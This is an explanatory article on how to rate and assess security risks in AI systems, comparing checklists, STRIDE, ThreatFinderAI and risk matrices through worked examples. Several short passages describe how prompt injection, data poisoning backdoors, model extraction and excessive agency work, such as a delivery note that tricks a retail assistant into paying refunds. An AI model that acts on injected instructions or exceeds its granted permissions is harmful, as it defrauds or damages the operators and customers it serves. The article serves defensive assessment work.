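# Technical rigour and usability in security risk assessments of AI systems

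## What an AI security risk assessment does, and what rigour and usability mean

A security risk assessment is a structured judgement of what attackers could do to a system, how likely and how harmful that would be, and what to do about it. Organisations carry out these assessments before they buy, launch or change a system, and many now have to assess chatbots, fraud filters, coding assistants and software agents. The methods range from one-page checklists to simulations of financial losses and rules that a computer can check. A more demanding method may find more threats and provide better support for its conclusions, but it may also take weeks, confuse the manager who has to act on the results, or go unused. Researchers have studied this tension mostly on ordinary software, so much of the evidence applies to AI systems only by analogy.

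An assessment is one part of risk management, the ongoing work of handling all of an organisation's risks. Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that people often conflate the two. A company can have a risk management policy without ever having assessed a particular chatbot.

### From scope to decision

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2012, divides the work into preparing for an assessment, conducting it, communicating its results and maintaining it. The guide covers information systems in general and predates today's chatbots, but its steps also apply to AI systems.

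Suppose an online retailer wants to launch an assistant built on a large language model, an AI that produces text in reply to text. The assistant answers customers, looks up their orders and can pay refunds of up to £50 without human approval. The assessor first defines the scope by specifying the version of the assistant, the databases it connects to, the period covered and the decision the assessment will inform. The developers describe the system, often with a data flow diagram. The head of customer service, as business owner, identifies the assets, meaning the things worth protecting. These include order histories, the refund budget and the shop's reputation.

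Security staff then work out how an attacker could reach those assets, perhaps using a list of threat types such as STRIDE. NIST recommends analysing whole scenarios rather than isolated weaknesses, because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others. For example, a fraudster places a small order and uses the delivery note to instruct the assistant to pay a refund. When the assistant later summarises the order, it treats the note as a command and pays the refund. An assessor can start from attackers, assets or known weaknesses, but each starting point can hide some risks, so NIST suggests a second search from a different one.

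In the guide, likelihood combines the chance that someone starts the attack with the chance that the attack then does harm, both within a stated period. Suppose security staff put the first at 60% for the coming year and the second at 20%. The overall likelihood is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%. The business owner estimates that a successful fraudster would obtain about 800 refunds of £50 before anyone noticed, an impact of £40,000. If this happens at most once a year, the expected loss is 0.12 × £40,000 = £4,800. Many assessors would write "moderate" and "high" instead of these numbers, then look up the rating for that pair in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact categories.

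Financial loss is only part of the impact. The same trick might reveal another customer's address, and a lawyer would have to determine which notification duties or contract penalties would follow. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) separates damage to the information system from the harm that people suffer as a result. When a model reveals a customer's personal information, the operator has a breach of confidentiality and the customer loses privacy. An assessor who interviews only developers will probably record the breach but miss the harm to the customer.

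The assessor then considers controls, which are measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful. Suppose a daily cap on refunds and staff approval for new accounts would cut the chance of success to 5% and the loss to £10,000. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place, would be 0.6 × 0.05 × £10,000 = £300 a year. That figure applies only to the attack the assessor had in mind. Attackers respond to controls by changing their timing, target or method, which NIST calls threat shifting. For example, a fraudster blocked from refunds may go after gift-card codes.

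Managers decide whether to accept the residual risk, ask for more controls, drop the refund function or pass part of the loss to an insurer. On the figures above, the controls save £4,500 a year, so if staff approval costs £6,000 a year in wages, a manager could reasonably refuse it unless the lawyers' part of the impact justifies the expense. The assessor then has to keep the result up to date. This can be awkward with AI because a supplier may replace the model underneath a product without the product's own code changing.

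### Security, safety and what AI adds

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. If the retailer's assistant advises a customer to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, that is a safety failure, even though no attacker is involved. If a fraudster persuades the assistant to pay refunds, that is a security failure. The two can overlap, because an attack can set off a hazard. Khlaaf concludes from this distinction that threat modelling, the part of an assessment that describes a system and lists the ways to attack it, is poorly suited to finding the harms that a model causes while working normally.

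AI systems are open to all the ordinary attacks on servers, passwords and networks, and also to attacks that exploit the way a model's behaviour comes from data. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) contrasts the field with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions. No comparable proof exists for the learning algorithms in wide use, and the defences are mostly measures that seem to work in practice. An assessor can therefore seldom write that a control removes a vulnerability, and can usually say only that it lowers the likelihood of a successful attack by some uncertain amount.

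Five threats recur throughout the literature on AI security.

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model behave in ways its developer did not intend. The delivery note is an example, and so is a product review with a hidden instruction for the assistant to recommend one brand.

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the data from which a model learns. A gang might make hundreds of small, honest returns to a retailer, all with the same odd spelling in the address, until the fraud filter learns to associate that spelling with legitimate returns. The gang then uses the same spelling on large false claims. NIST classifies this as a backdoor attack and notes that it requires influence over both the training data and the later inputs.

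Sensitive data can leak without any break-in. For example, an employee might paste a customer's bank details into a chat with an AI assistant, the developers might use the chat to train the next version, and that version might repeat the details to a stranger. Encrypting the training data does not remove this risk, because people may still be able to extract information about that data by querying the finished model.

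Model extraction is the theft of information about the model itself. A competitor could send the assistant a hundred thousand questions and train a copy on the answers. The competitor would need only permission to ask questions.

Finally, excessive agency concerns what the system is able to do. The retailer's assistant needs to read orders, but a developer has given it an account that can also delete them, and one ambiguous message leads it to cancel everything a customer has bought. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the weakness by the damaging action, whatever caused the model's output, so it covers model errors as well as attacks, which makes security hard to separate from safety here.

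### Two catalogues of threats

Most methods for assessing the security risks of AI systems draw on one or both of two public catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, compiled from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams (groups that attack a system with its owner's permission). ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS holds 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security vendor Expel updated in August 2026. The catalogue is growing quickly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through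 Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project with industry helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them concerning language models and agents. MITRE now issues a new release every month, and users can filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

The OWASP list is much shorter, with ten categories. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation, and its volunteers published the current edition in August 2026 after weighing experts' opinions against records of incidents. According to SC Media, the categories are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks (such as a tampered third-party model), poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of the model),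 misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Hidden context is text that the developer gives the model but does not mean users to see, such as its standing instructions. Vectors and embeddings are the numerical form in which many systems store documents for a model to search. Model extraction has no separate entry; Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* places the cloning of models under unbounded consumption, since cloning a model requires an unrestricted supply of its answers.

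Both catalogues list mitigations as well as threats. For prompt injection, OWASP advises assuming that the attack will eventually succeed and limiting what the model can then do. For the retailer, this means relying on the refund cap rather than a cleverer filter. No catalogue can provide the likelihood or impact of a threat for a given system. Prompt injection is first on the OWASP list, but it hardly matters for an internal tool that can only summarise the canteen menu.

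### Rigour has four parts

NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". Breaking rigour into coverage, reliability, validity and traceability helps to judge how well a particular assessment measures risk.

Coverage is the share of relevant threats that an assessment finds. If twenty threats matter to the retailer and the assessor lists twelve of them, coverage is 60%. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the relevant threats. Researchers usually substitute a list that experts have drawn up. Listing irrelevant threats also doesn't lower coverage, so an assessor who copies out every technique in ATLAS will score well but leave the developers with a hundred items to sift.

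Reliability is the extent to which assessments of the same system agree, whether they are done by different assessors or by the same assessor twice. NIST's guide uses "reproducibility" to mean that different experts get the same result from the same data, and "repeatability" to mean that an organisation can repeat an assessment later in a comparable way. The guide notes that assessors are more likely to disagree on ratings such as "high" and "low" unless the organisation defines each level clearly or supplies examples.

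Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose two assessors examine the retailer's assistant using a design document that predates its refund function. Both rate prompt injection "low" because a chatbot that can only talk can do little damage. Their ratings are perfectly reliable, since they agree, but both are wrong because they overlook the refund function. The ratings lack validity, which is the agreement between the assessed risk and the real one.

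Validity is the hardest part to check because the real risk can't be observed directly. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a serious incident at 5% a year, another puts it at 20%, and a year passes without a serious incident. The first assessor gave that outcome a probability of 0.95 and the second gave it 0.80, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. Ten such years would raise the ratio to between five and six to one, but hardly any AI system stays the same for that long. Studies of assessment methods therefore tend to measure coverage or reliability, neither of which is a substitute for validity.

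A verdict is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the evidence behind it. A rating that links to a test log is traceable, though it may still be wrong if the log is for last year's model. An experienced attacker's hunch can be right even when nothing is written down. Using numbers does not guarantee traceability either. NIST observes that a quantitative assessment loses much of its rigour when subjective judgement is hidden inside it. The 60% and 20% in the refund example look exact, but a reader who cannot find out where they came from cannot challenge them.

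### Usability has five parts

Usability is how well an assessment's intended users can carry it out, understand it and act on it with the time and skill they have. These users include the assessor and readers such as a manager or regulator.

Effort is the time and money an assessment takes, which should include the hours of every developer and lawyer the assessor consults. Ease of learning is how soon a newcomer can apply the method competently. Comprehension is whether readers understand the result correctly. Actionability is whether they can tell what to do next. A red square labelled "prompt injection" may be clear but not show developers what to change. Continued use is whether the organisation still applies the method a year later, after the consultant has left. As with the parts of rigour, a method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a method that takes only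 ten minutes can produce a score that nobody can interpret.

Researchers often quantify usability with the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that John Brooke devised at the Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s. Respondents rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scorer subtracts 1 from each odd answer, subtracts each even answer from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5 to get a score between 0 and 100. Answering 3 throughout gives 50. The average across several hundred studies of all sorts of products is near 68, so a score of 68 means roughly average usability, not 68% of perfection.

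The ten statements concern matters such as complexity, the need for technical help and the speed of learning. One covers whether the respondent felt confident, but none covers whether the output was correct, which most respondents could not tell. A tool that returned "low risk" at the press of a button would probably score very well. The scale also misses much of usability itself, because the people who fill it in have usually operated the tool but not had to read its report, and saying they would like to use it often is weak evidence that they will.

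### Compliance, and what counts as a trade-off

Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, standard or contract. Organisations easily mistake it for rigour or usability, but it is distinct from both. NIST's guide sets no specific requirements for the formality, rigour or level of detail of an assessment, so an agency can follow it with three pages or three hundred. A retailer whose contract calls for "an annual AI risk assessment" complies by filing one, even if the assessment missed half the threats and nobody read it. A team may also do careful, useful work and fail an audit because it used the wrong template. Khlaaf warns that loosely using terms that imply compliance with established safety and security properties can give stakeholders a false sense of safety.

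Two assessment methods present a trade-off between rigour and usability when one is more rigorous and the other more usable. NIST says that the expert time and tools that quantitative assessment requires can in some cases outweigh its benefits, including its rigour. This is a more careful claim than the one people often make, that the trade-off is inevitable.

Suppose the retailer measures rigour by coverage and usability by hours of work, and tries three methods on its assistant. It finds 8 of 20 threats in two hours with a checklist, 14 in ten hours with a workshop, and 7 in twelve hours with a long, badly worded form. Choosing between the checklist and the workshop involves a trade-off, because the retailer has to decide whether six more threats are worth eight more hours. The form is worse than both on both measures, so anyone using it could find more threats in less time by switching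 to the workshop, or perhaps by rewriting the form.

A study can establish a trade-off between rigour and usability only if it measures both, so measuring only ease of use or only the number of threats found is not enough. Even when a study measures both, a method may do better on one part of rigour and worse on another. If the workshop finds more threats than the checklist but its ratings vary more between teams, nobody can call it more rigorous without first deciding how much loss of reliability the extra coverage justifies. The trade-off can also differ between organisations. A bank with a security department may easily spare ten hours for an assessment that a firm of six would skip because it takes that long.

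## Assessment methods worked through on one system

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal advisory company, subject to Swiss privacy law, that wants a language model to draft its objection letters. At present an adviser studies a customer's case and asks an assistant to fill in a template. The work is repetitive, and the company already keeps its customer records in a cloud-based customer relationship management (CRM) system. In the planned system, software would combine the customer's record with a case file from a third party's web service into a prompt and send it to a language model on a second cloud platform. The adviser would then check the letter.

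The researchers applied only their own tool, ThreatFinderAI, and the company did not let them publish its architecture diagram. The checklist and STRIDE analyses below are therefore illustrations based on the researchers' description of the system.

### A checklist

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists about thirty main questions for security reviews at Microsoft. The questions are meant to let security engineers and data scientists discuss attacks without learning each other's trade. Answering them requires someone who knows the planned system and probably takes a few hours.

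Several of the questions expose gaps. The company must answer yes when asked whether the model can output sensitive data, because every prompt contains a customer's details. The question about whether the source of the data gave permission may reveal that the company never asked its customers if it could send their details to a model provider. When asked how anyone would notice outputs that are wrong but cause no error message, the company can point only to the adviser who reads each letter. To answer a question about third-party dependencies, it must explain why it trusts the CRM host, the model provider and the case-file service.

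Many other questions are about training data, because Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. The company doesn't train any models, so it can mark these questions "not applicable". None of the questions mention prompt injection, which became a common concern only with later language models. The company ends up with a page of answers and a few gaps to close. The guidance rates the severity of attacks in general, but it cannot rank the gaps for this company.

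### STRIDE on a data flow diagram

STRIDE is a list of six types of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. Each type violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A thief logs in as an adviser and requests letters about strangers |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a customer's record, so the letter disputes the wrong claim |
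| Repudiation | Non-repudiability | An adviser denies having approved a letter, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A prompt reveals a customer's name and debts to the model provider |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests blocks the model on the day of a deadline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An assistant uses the drafting software to read records closed to assistants |

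The assessor looks for these threats on a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the four kinds of element in a basic diagram: external entities (people or outside systems), processes, data stores and data flows. Assessors usually add trust boundaries, which mark where data pass from one party's control to another's.

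The company's diagram might have two external entities (the adviser and the case-file service), two processes (the software that builds the prompt and the language model) and two data stores (the CRM and an archive of finished letters). Six flows connect them: the adviser's request, the customer record, the case file, the prompt, the draft and the approved letter. Trust boundaries separate the company from its three suppliers.

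In the usual form of STRIDE, the assessor considers spoofing and repudiation for each external entity, all six threats for each process, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for each store and flow. For the twelve elements here, the assessor must answer (2 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (6 × 3) = 40 questions. This is more work than the checklist, but each question concerns a particular part of this system, and a reader can see which parts the assessor examined.

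With STRIDE, however, the assessor still has to think of the attacks. Suppose the company's opponent in a dispute submits a document with a line of white text instructing the model to concede that the customer missed the deadline. The document reaches the company unaltered from the genuine case-file service, so an assessor who checks that flow for tampering may find nothing wrong. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system receives data and instructions in a single stream. Microsoft recommends treating the assembly of the prompt as its own security boundary. On the company's diagram, the assessor would draw that boundary around the software that builds the prompt and ask what a hostile case file could do inside it.

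### Three adaptations for AI

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, adapt the method by asking how each asset could fail. Their procedure, STRIDE-AI, borrows failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from engineering. The owner of an asset lists what it should do, managers add the ways in which it could fail, and a security analyst works out which property each failure violates and so which STRIDE threat applies. (A separate framework from 2026, also called *STRIDE-AI*, adapts STRIDE to generative AI.)

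Mauri and Damiani demonstrate the procedure on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Its training data need integrity and authenticity, so the analyst considers tampering and spoofing. For tampering, the analyst draws a tree of the ways an attacker could succeed. The analyst can delete the branch for injecting invented sensor readings, because devices at the plants sign the real ones. The branch for changing the labels the model learns from stays, because the operator adds the labels after the devices have signed the readings. The analyst then ranks the threats with DREAD, which scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Mauri and Damiani accept that these scores are subjective and use them only for a quick first ranking.

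At the law company, the prompt is an asset that must give the model the facts without identifying the customer. If the software fails to remove a name, confidentiality is lost, and the corresponding threat is information disclosure. Much of the published guidance on failures would not help the company because it covers training and validation data.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss start from attacks instead of assets in *ADMIn* (2024). They argue that an asset-centred approach suits developers but may not be best for organisations that buy AI software. The assessor takes a standard diagram of how developers build and deploy such software, deletes the processes that do not apply and adds any that are missing. The assessor then goes through these processes and attaches attacks from a catalogue, which groups them into attacks on the dataset, the model and the input. Relating the results to STRIDE is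 optional.

Kumar and colleagues tried this method with the developers of two image-recognition products. One product detects potholes, and the method rightly led its developers to ask whether someone could intercept data on the way to or from the model. They agreed that someone could, but left the threat out because they trusted their cloud provider, and nobody tested whether that trust was justified.

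For the law company, most of the diagram would disappear, leaving mainly attacks on the input, including prompt injection. ADMIn catalogues attacks, so it is a poor fit for the company's most obvious problem, which is that an ordinary prompt can disclose a customer's details to the model provider without any attacker.

Researchers at Ericsson wrote the third adaptation for future 6G mobile networks that offer AI to customers as a service. *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (Gülen, Tuna and colleagues, 2024) analyses the threats to such a service and discusses mitigations. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who later compared the framework with ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI in a small company, describe it as a data flow diagram with assets grouped into data, model, environment and process. Each group has a list of STRIDE threats and possible mitigations. An assessor at the law company could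 look up "data" and start from that list, which requires less imagination than answering the forty bare questions.

### ThreatFinderAI in seven steps

ThreatFinderAI automates the lookup. It grew out of Sharif's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems*, which proposed a five-step method for identifying vulnerabilities. The 2024 version has seven steps and ends by estimating financial impact. Von der Assen and colleagues tested it in a workshop with seven users and also applied it to the law company to find out which threats the language model would bring, which controls could help and whether the plan posed a strategic risk.

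The first step is to choose an objective. With an expert from the company, the researchers chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the key property. They considered the integrity of the letters less critical because an adviser would check each one, and availability less critical because staff could still write letters by hand.

Next, a specialist in cloud systems, whom the researchers call the architect, drew the system in the tool's diagram editor. The editor offers 72 symbols for AI assets, each with a hidden label, such as "data" or "model", that the software can read. The published description of the company's diagram is brief, but *ThreatFinderAI* (Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar one for a customer-care assistant. That diagram has three trust boundaries, around the public web application, the organisation's private cloud and the outside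 model provider, and it traces a customer's question to the prompt.

In the third step, the tool extracted ten assets from the law company's diagram. Because the objective was data confidentiality, it displayed only four: customer information, case files, the input to the prompt and the output. The team set the case files aside as not directly critical, since they came from an outside service, and concentrated on customer information.

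The fourth step is a search for threats. The tool can query three collections: a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. The architect had not used the OWASP AI Exchange before but chose it because they knew other OWASP projects. The tool suggested six threats to the data's confidentiality.

In the fifth step a person decides which suggestions matter. The company would not use customer data to train or refine a model, so the architect filtered out threats that arise during development. Three remained:

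- sensitive data leaking to the provider through the prompt;
- sensitive data appearing in the output, such as customer information or copyrighted text;
- theft of data from the CRM.

The company already faced the third threat, with or without a language model, so the team carried only the first two forward.

The sixth step is choosing controls. For leaks through the prompt, the tool proposed sending less data, removing identifying details, restricting access to customer information, and encrypting the connection. For sensitive output, it proposed filtering sensitive fields, monitoring and retaining the output, and having a person review it. The company considered all of these feasible. The researchers concluded that the design should include software that anonymises each prompt automatically, a log of inputs and outputs, and a review of every letter before use.

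The result is far more specific than a checklist, and a reader can trace each threat to an asset and a published source. But narrowing ten assets to two threats depended on human judgement at almost every stage, and the decision to set the case files aside looks doubtful. A hostile case file is the most likely route for prompt injection, and the team later brought the files back into the analysis as a source of copyright disputes. A company that made integrity its key property would have ended up with a different list. The paper does not report how many hours the expert and the architect spent, so readers cannot tell how much work the extra detail took.

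### From threats to francs

The seventh step estimates the residual risk in monetary terms. The team expected the controls to fail sometimes. Failed anonymisation could expose personal data, which might bring fines and drive customers away. A reviewer might also overlook copyrighted text from the commercial case-file service, which could lead to a legal dispute.

For each of these outcomes, someone estimates the lowest and highest number of events, the lowest and highest loss per event, and a level of confidence in those ranges. ThreatFinderAI turns the estimates into two probability distributions. The tool models losses with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so losses are never negative and a few are much larger than the rest. It models the number of events with a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent events that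 occur at a steady average rate.

The program then performs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it draws random values from both distributions and records the total loss. It did 100,000 runs for the company. The "optimistic" loss is the amount that 20% of the runs do not exceed, and the "pessimistic" loss is the amount that 80% do not exceed. The "expected" loss is the median, although "expected loss" normally means the average.

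Von der Assen and colleagues published these estimates and results, with losses in Swiss francs (CHF):

| Outcome | Events in ten years | Loss per event | Confidence | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 90% | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 90% | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
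| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 95% | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

They concluded that the language model could pose a strategic risk unless the company decided how much risk it was willing to accept. They suggested letting customers choose between a cheaper, partly automated service and a more expensive one from an expert as one response. Customers who knew about the model might be less likely to leave after a failure.

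### Checking one line of the result

The paper gives neither the fitted event rate nor the parameters of the loss distribution, so readers can check its figures only by making assumptions. The following calculation for customer losses, which is not in the paper, treats CHF 100,000 and CHF 500,000 as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the loss from one event. It assumes that events and losses are independent, and that events average 2.5 per decade, halfway between 0 and 5. That rate fits the estimate well, since a Poisson distribution with this average gives five events or fewer in 96% of decades.

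The logarithm of the loss then has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile:

μ = (ln 100,000 + ln 500,000) / 2 ≈ 12.318

σ = (ln 500,000 − ln 100,000) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.489

The average loss per event is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about CHF 252,000. With 2.5 events over ten years, the average total loss is about CHF 630,000. The median total, which is the proper comparison with the paper's "expected" loss, is about CHF 560,000. The published figure is CHF 1,822,151, more than three times the median.

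The pessimistic figure is also hard to explain. The paper reports that losses exceed CHF 2,667,088 in one simulated decade in five, but five events at the upper loss of CHF 500,000 would cost only CHF 2,500,000. On the assumptions above, the threshold would be about CHF 980,000. Reproducing the published median with losses of this size would require an average of about 7.5 events in ten years. Five or fewer events would then occur in only 24% of decades, although the estimate gave that range 90% confidence.

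The line for legal disputes has a similar problem, which a different reading of the loss range would not remove because it does not depend on the size of the losses. The line's median is above zero, so at least half of the simulated decades must contain a dispute. That requires a Poisson rate of at least 0.69, at which about 15% of decades would contain two or more disputes. An estimate of 0 to 1 disputes with 95% confidence leaves only 5% outside that range.

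The program may interpret the ranges differently, or the program or the table may contain an error. The source code is public, so a programmer could investigate, but the company's managers could hardly do so. They would not even be sure what period the results cover, because the estimates are for ten years but the results are described as an "annualized loss expectation".

This uncertainty could change the decision. Suppose the drafting system would save the company CHF 100,000 a year, or CHF 1 million over ten years. The system may be worth having if customer losses are likely to cost CHF 630,000, but not if they are likely to cost CHF 1.8 million. If the CHF 1.8 million is an annual figure, the losses would be 18 times the savings. The published result is given to the franc, but readers cannot tell which of these cases applies, which makes the simulation less traceable than the list of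 threats that preceded it.

Customer losses remain the largest of the three risks under the simpler assumptions, followed by legal disputes and then fines, so the company would still know where to concentrate. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct while data on AI risks are scarce. They defend the simulation as an aid to discussion and a way for experts to express uncertainty. Rough figures are enough for that purpose, and "between one and three million" would have conveyed the uncertainty better than "1,822,151".

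Microsoft has a more basic objection to multiplying impact by likelihood. In a system with huge numbers of users, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, and the small probability gives managers false comfort. Microsoft would rank risks by impact and use likelihood only to choose the response. The law company would need about 200 years to reach a million letters at 20 per working day, so the argument from scale hardly applies to it, but the warning about false comfort still does because an average can hide a rare leak that would ruin the business.

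### Objections to borrowed techniques

Khlaaf argues that AI assessors have taken techniques from safety and security engineering without regard to the conditions they were designed for. FMEA, the basis of STRIDE-AI, comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, because of its design. If the law company's anonymiser does not recognise double-barrelled surnames, it will keep missing them until someone changes it, and engineers would learn little about the cause from an average time between failures.

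FMEA also concentrates on components, while some failures arise only from their interaction. Suppose the anonymiser removes the customer's name from the CRM record as specified, but the case file repeats the name in a scanned letter. Each component works as intended, but the prompt still identifies the customer. Khlaaf objects that DREAD and similar scores are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities, so they do not model threats to the design as a whole.

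Some of these objections count more than others against STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani use FMEA mainly to prompt questions about what could go wrong, and they don't estimate random failure rates. Their questions also cover the interfaces between assets, so a careful analyst could find the name in the case file. Mauri and Damiani concede the point about DREAD. Khlaaf's point that threat modelling can miss harms from normal operation is harder to rebut for any of these methods. In the ThreatFinderAI case, choosing confidentiality as the objective drew attention away from customers who might receive a bad letter.

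Khlaaf instead proposes analysing hazards within an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The law company might likewise limit its system to objections to parking fines, written in German and checked by an adviser. If it later wanted the system to write letters about deportation orders, it would need a new assessment, even with the same model.

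The assessor describes these conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the vector (the part of the system through which harm could arise), protected characteristics such as disability or language, and the assets. The assessor considers combinations of entries and records the hazards that could result. For example, the model might write weaker objections for customers who describe their cases in poor German, causing some of them to lose disputes they should have won. A security assessment could easily overlook this hazard because it involves no attacker and no breach of confidentiality. The assessor rates each hazard for severity and frequency, chooses mitigations and repeats the rating until no undesirable risk remains.

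This approach would cover more kinds of harm, but it would take a great deal of work. Khlaaf lists eight kinds of people, nineteen protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which make 1,064 combinations before the assessor considers the vector. An assessor could dismiss many of them at a glance, but would still have to decide which. The proposal also leaves the hardest part of the rating, estimating likelihood, unsolved. Khlaaf puts this outside the proposal's scope and says that it will require new techniques. Until those exist, the assessor has to choose between words such as "occasional" and "remote", which can be as subjective as assigning a DREAD score.

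## Formal analysis of risk matrices, severity scores and rule-based verdicts

Assessors who can describe likelihood only as "occasional" or "remote" usually look up a rating in a risk matrix. The matrix can rank threats in the wrong order even when every category has been chosen correctly, and algebra alone can show when this happens. The same kind of analysis works on severity scores and on rules that a computer evaluates. The theory of risk matrices concerns risk in general, while the later scoring systems and rules deal with AI.

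### How a risk matrix reverses two threats

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) observed that standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt risk matrices, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Cox instead examined the matrices' mathematical properties, using expected loss as the benchmark.

Suppose the online retailer measures both probability and loss from 0 to 1, where a loss of 1 is £100,000, and splits each scale at 0.5. A threat is rated low if it falls in the lower half of both scales, high if it falls in the upper half of both, and medium otherwise.

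| Threat | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 (£20,250) | Low |
| Theft of order histories | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0275 (£2,750) | Medium |

A manager who follows the matrix would deal with the theft first, although the fraud's expected loss is more than seven times as large. This happens because the cells have horizontal and vertical edges, while threats with the same expected loss lie on a curve that cuts across the cells. The curve slopes downwards because a more probable threat must have a smaller loss to keep the expected loss the same. More cells make the errors smaller, but no rectangular grid can follow the curve.

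Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that probability and outcome do not define a risk until the decision maker has said how strongly they want to avoid each outcome. A manager could therefore give large losses extra weight, but that preference would have to be extreme to make the theft the worse risk in this pair. If the manager's dislike of a loss grows as a power k of its size, the theft is worse only when 0.05 × 0.55^k is greater than 0.45 × 0.45^k, which requires k to be at least about 11. With k at 11, a loss twice as large is about 2,000 times as bad.

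How often such reversals happen depends on the threats. If probability and loss are independent, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this matrix gives two randomly chosen threats the same rating 37.5% of the time, puts them in the right order about 58% of the time, and reverses them about 5% of the time. On these assumptions, its main weakness is that it gives so many pairs the same rating.

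Security threats are seldom spread so evenly. Many are either frequent with small losses or rare with large ones, which makes probability and loss negatively correlated. Cox warns that a matrix can then be "worse than useless". Suppose that the probability and loss of every threat add up to 0.75. A threat with 0.375 on both axes has an expected loss of about 0.14 and is rated low, while one with probability 0.15 and loss 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.09 and is rated medium. Every low threat has an expected loss above 0.125, and every medium threat has one below it. Whenever the matrix rates two of these threats differently, it ranks them in the wrong order, whereas a random ranking would be right half the time.

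### Rules for colouring the cells

Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like if it is to avoid the worst errors. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), sets out the three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every threat in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every threat in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a threat whose probability and loss both grow gradually cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
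- Consistent colouring: cells that contain equal risks have the same colour. No grid can achieve this throughout, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Under these conditions, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one or be in the bottom row or left column. A matrix needs at least three colours, and a two-by-two grid cannot meet all the conditions. For a three-by-three grid in three colours, only one pattern meets them. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four grid also has a green left column and bottom row, with four red cells at the top right and five yellow cells in between.

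When the categories in the three-by-three pattern are of equal width, the largest expected loss in a green cell is 1/3 × 1, or 0.33, and the smallest in the red cell is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44, so every red threat has a higher expected loss than every green one. A yellow threat, however, can have a lower expected loss than a green one. For example, a threat with probability 0.3 and loss 0.95 is green, with an expected loss of 0.285, while a threat with 0.35 on both axes is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.12.

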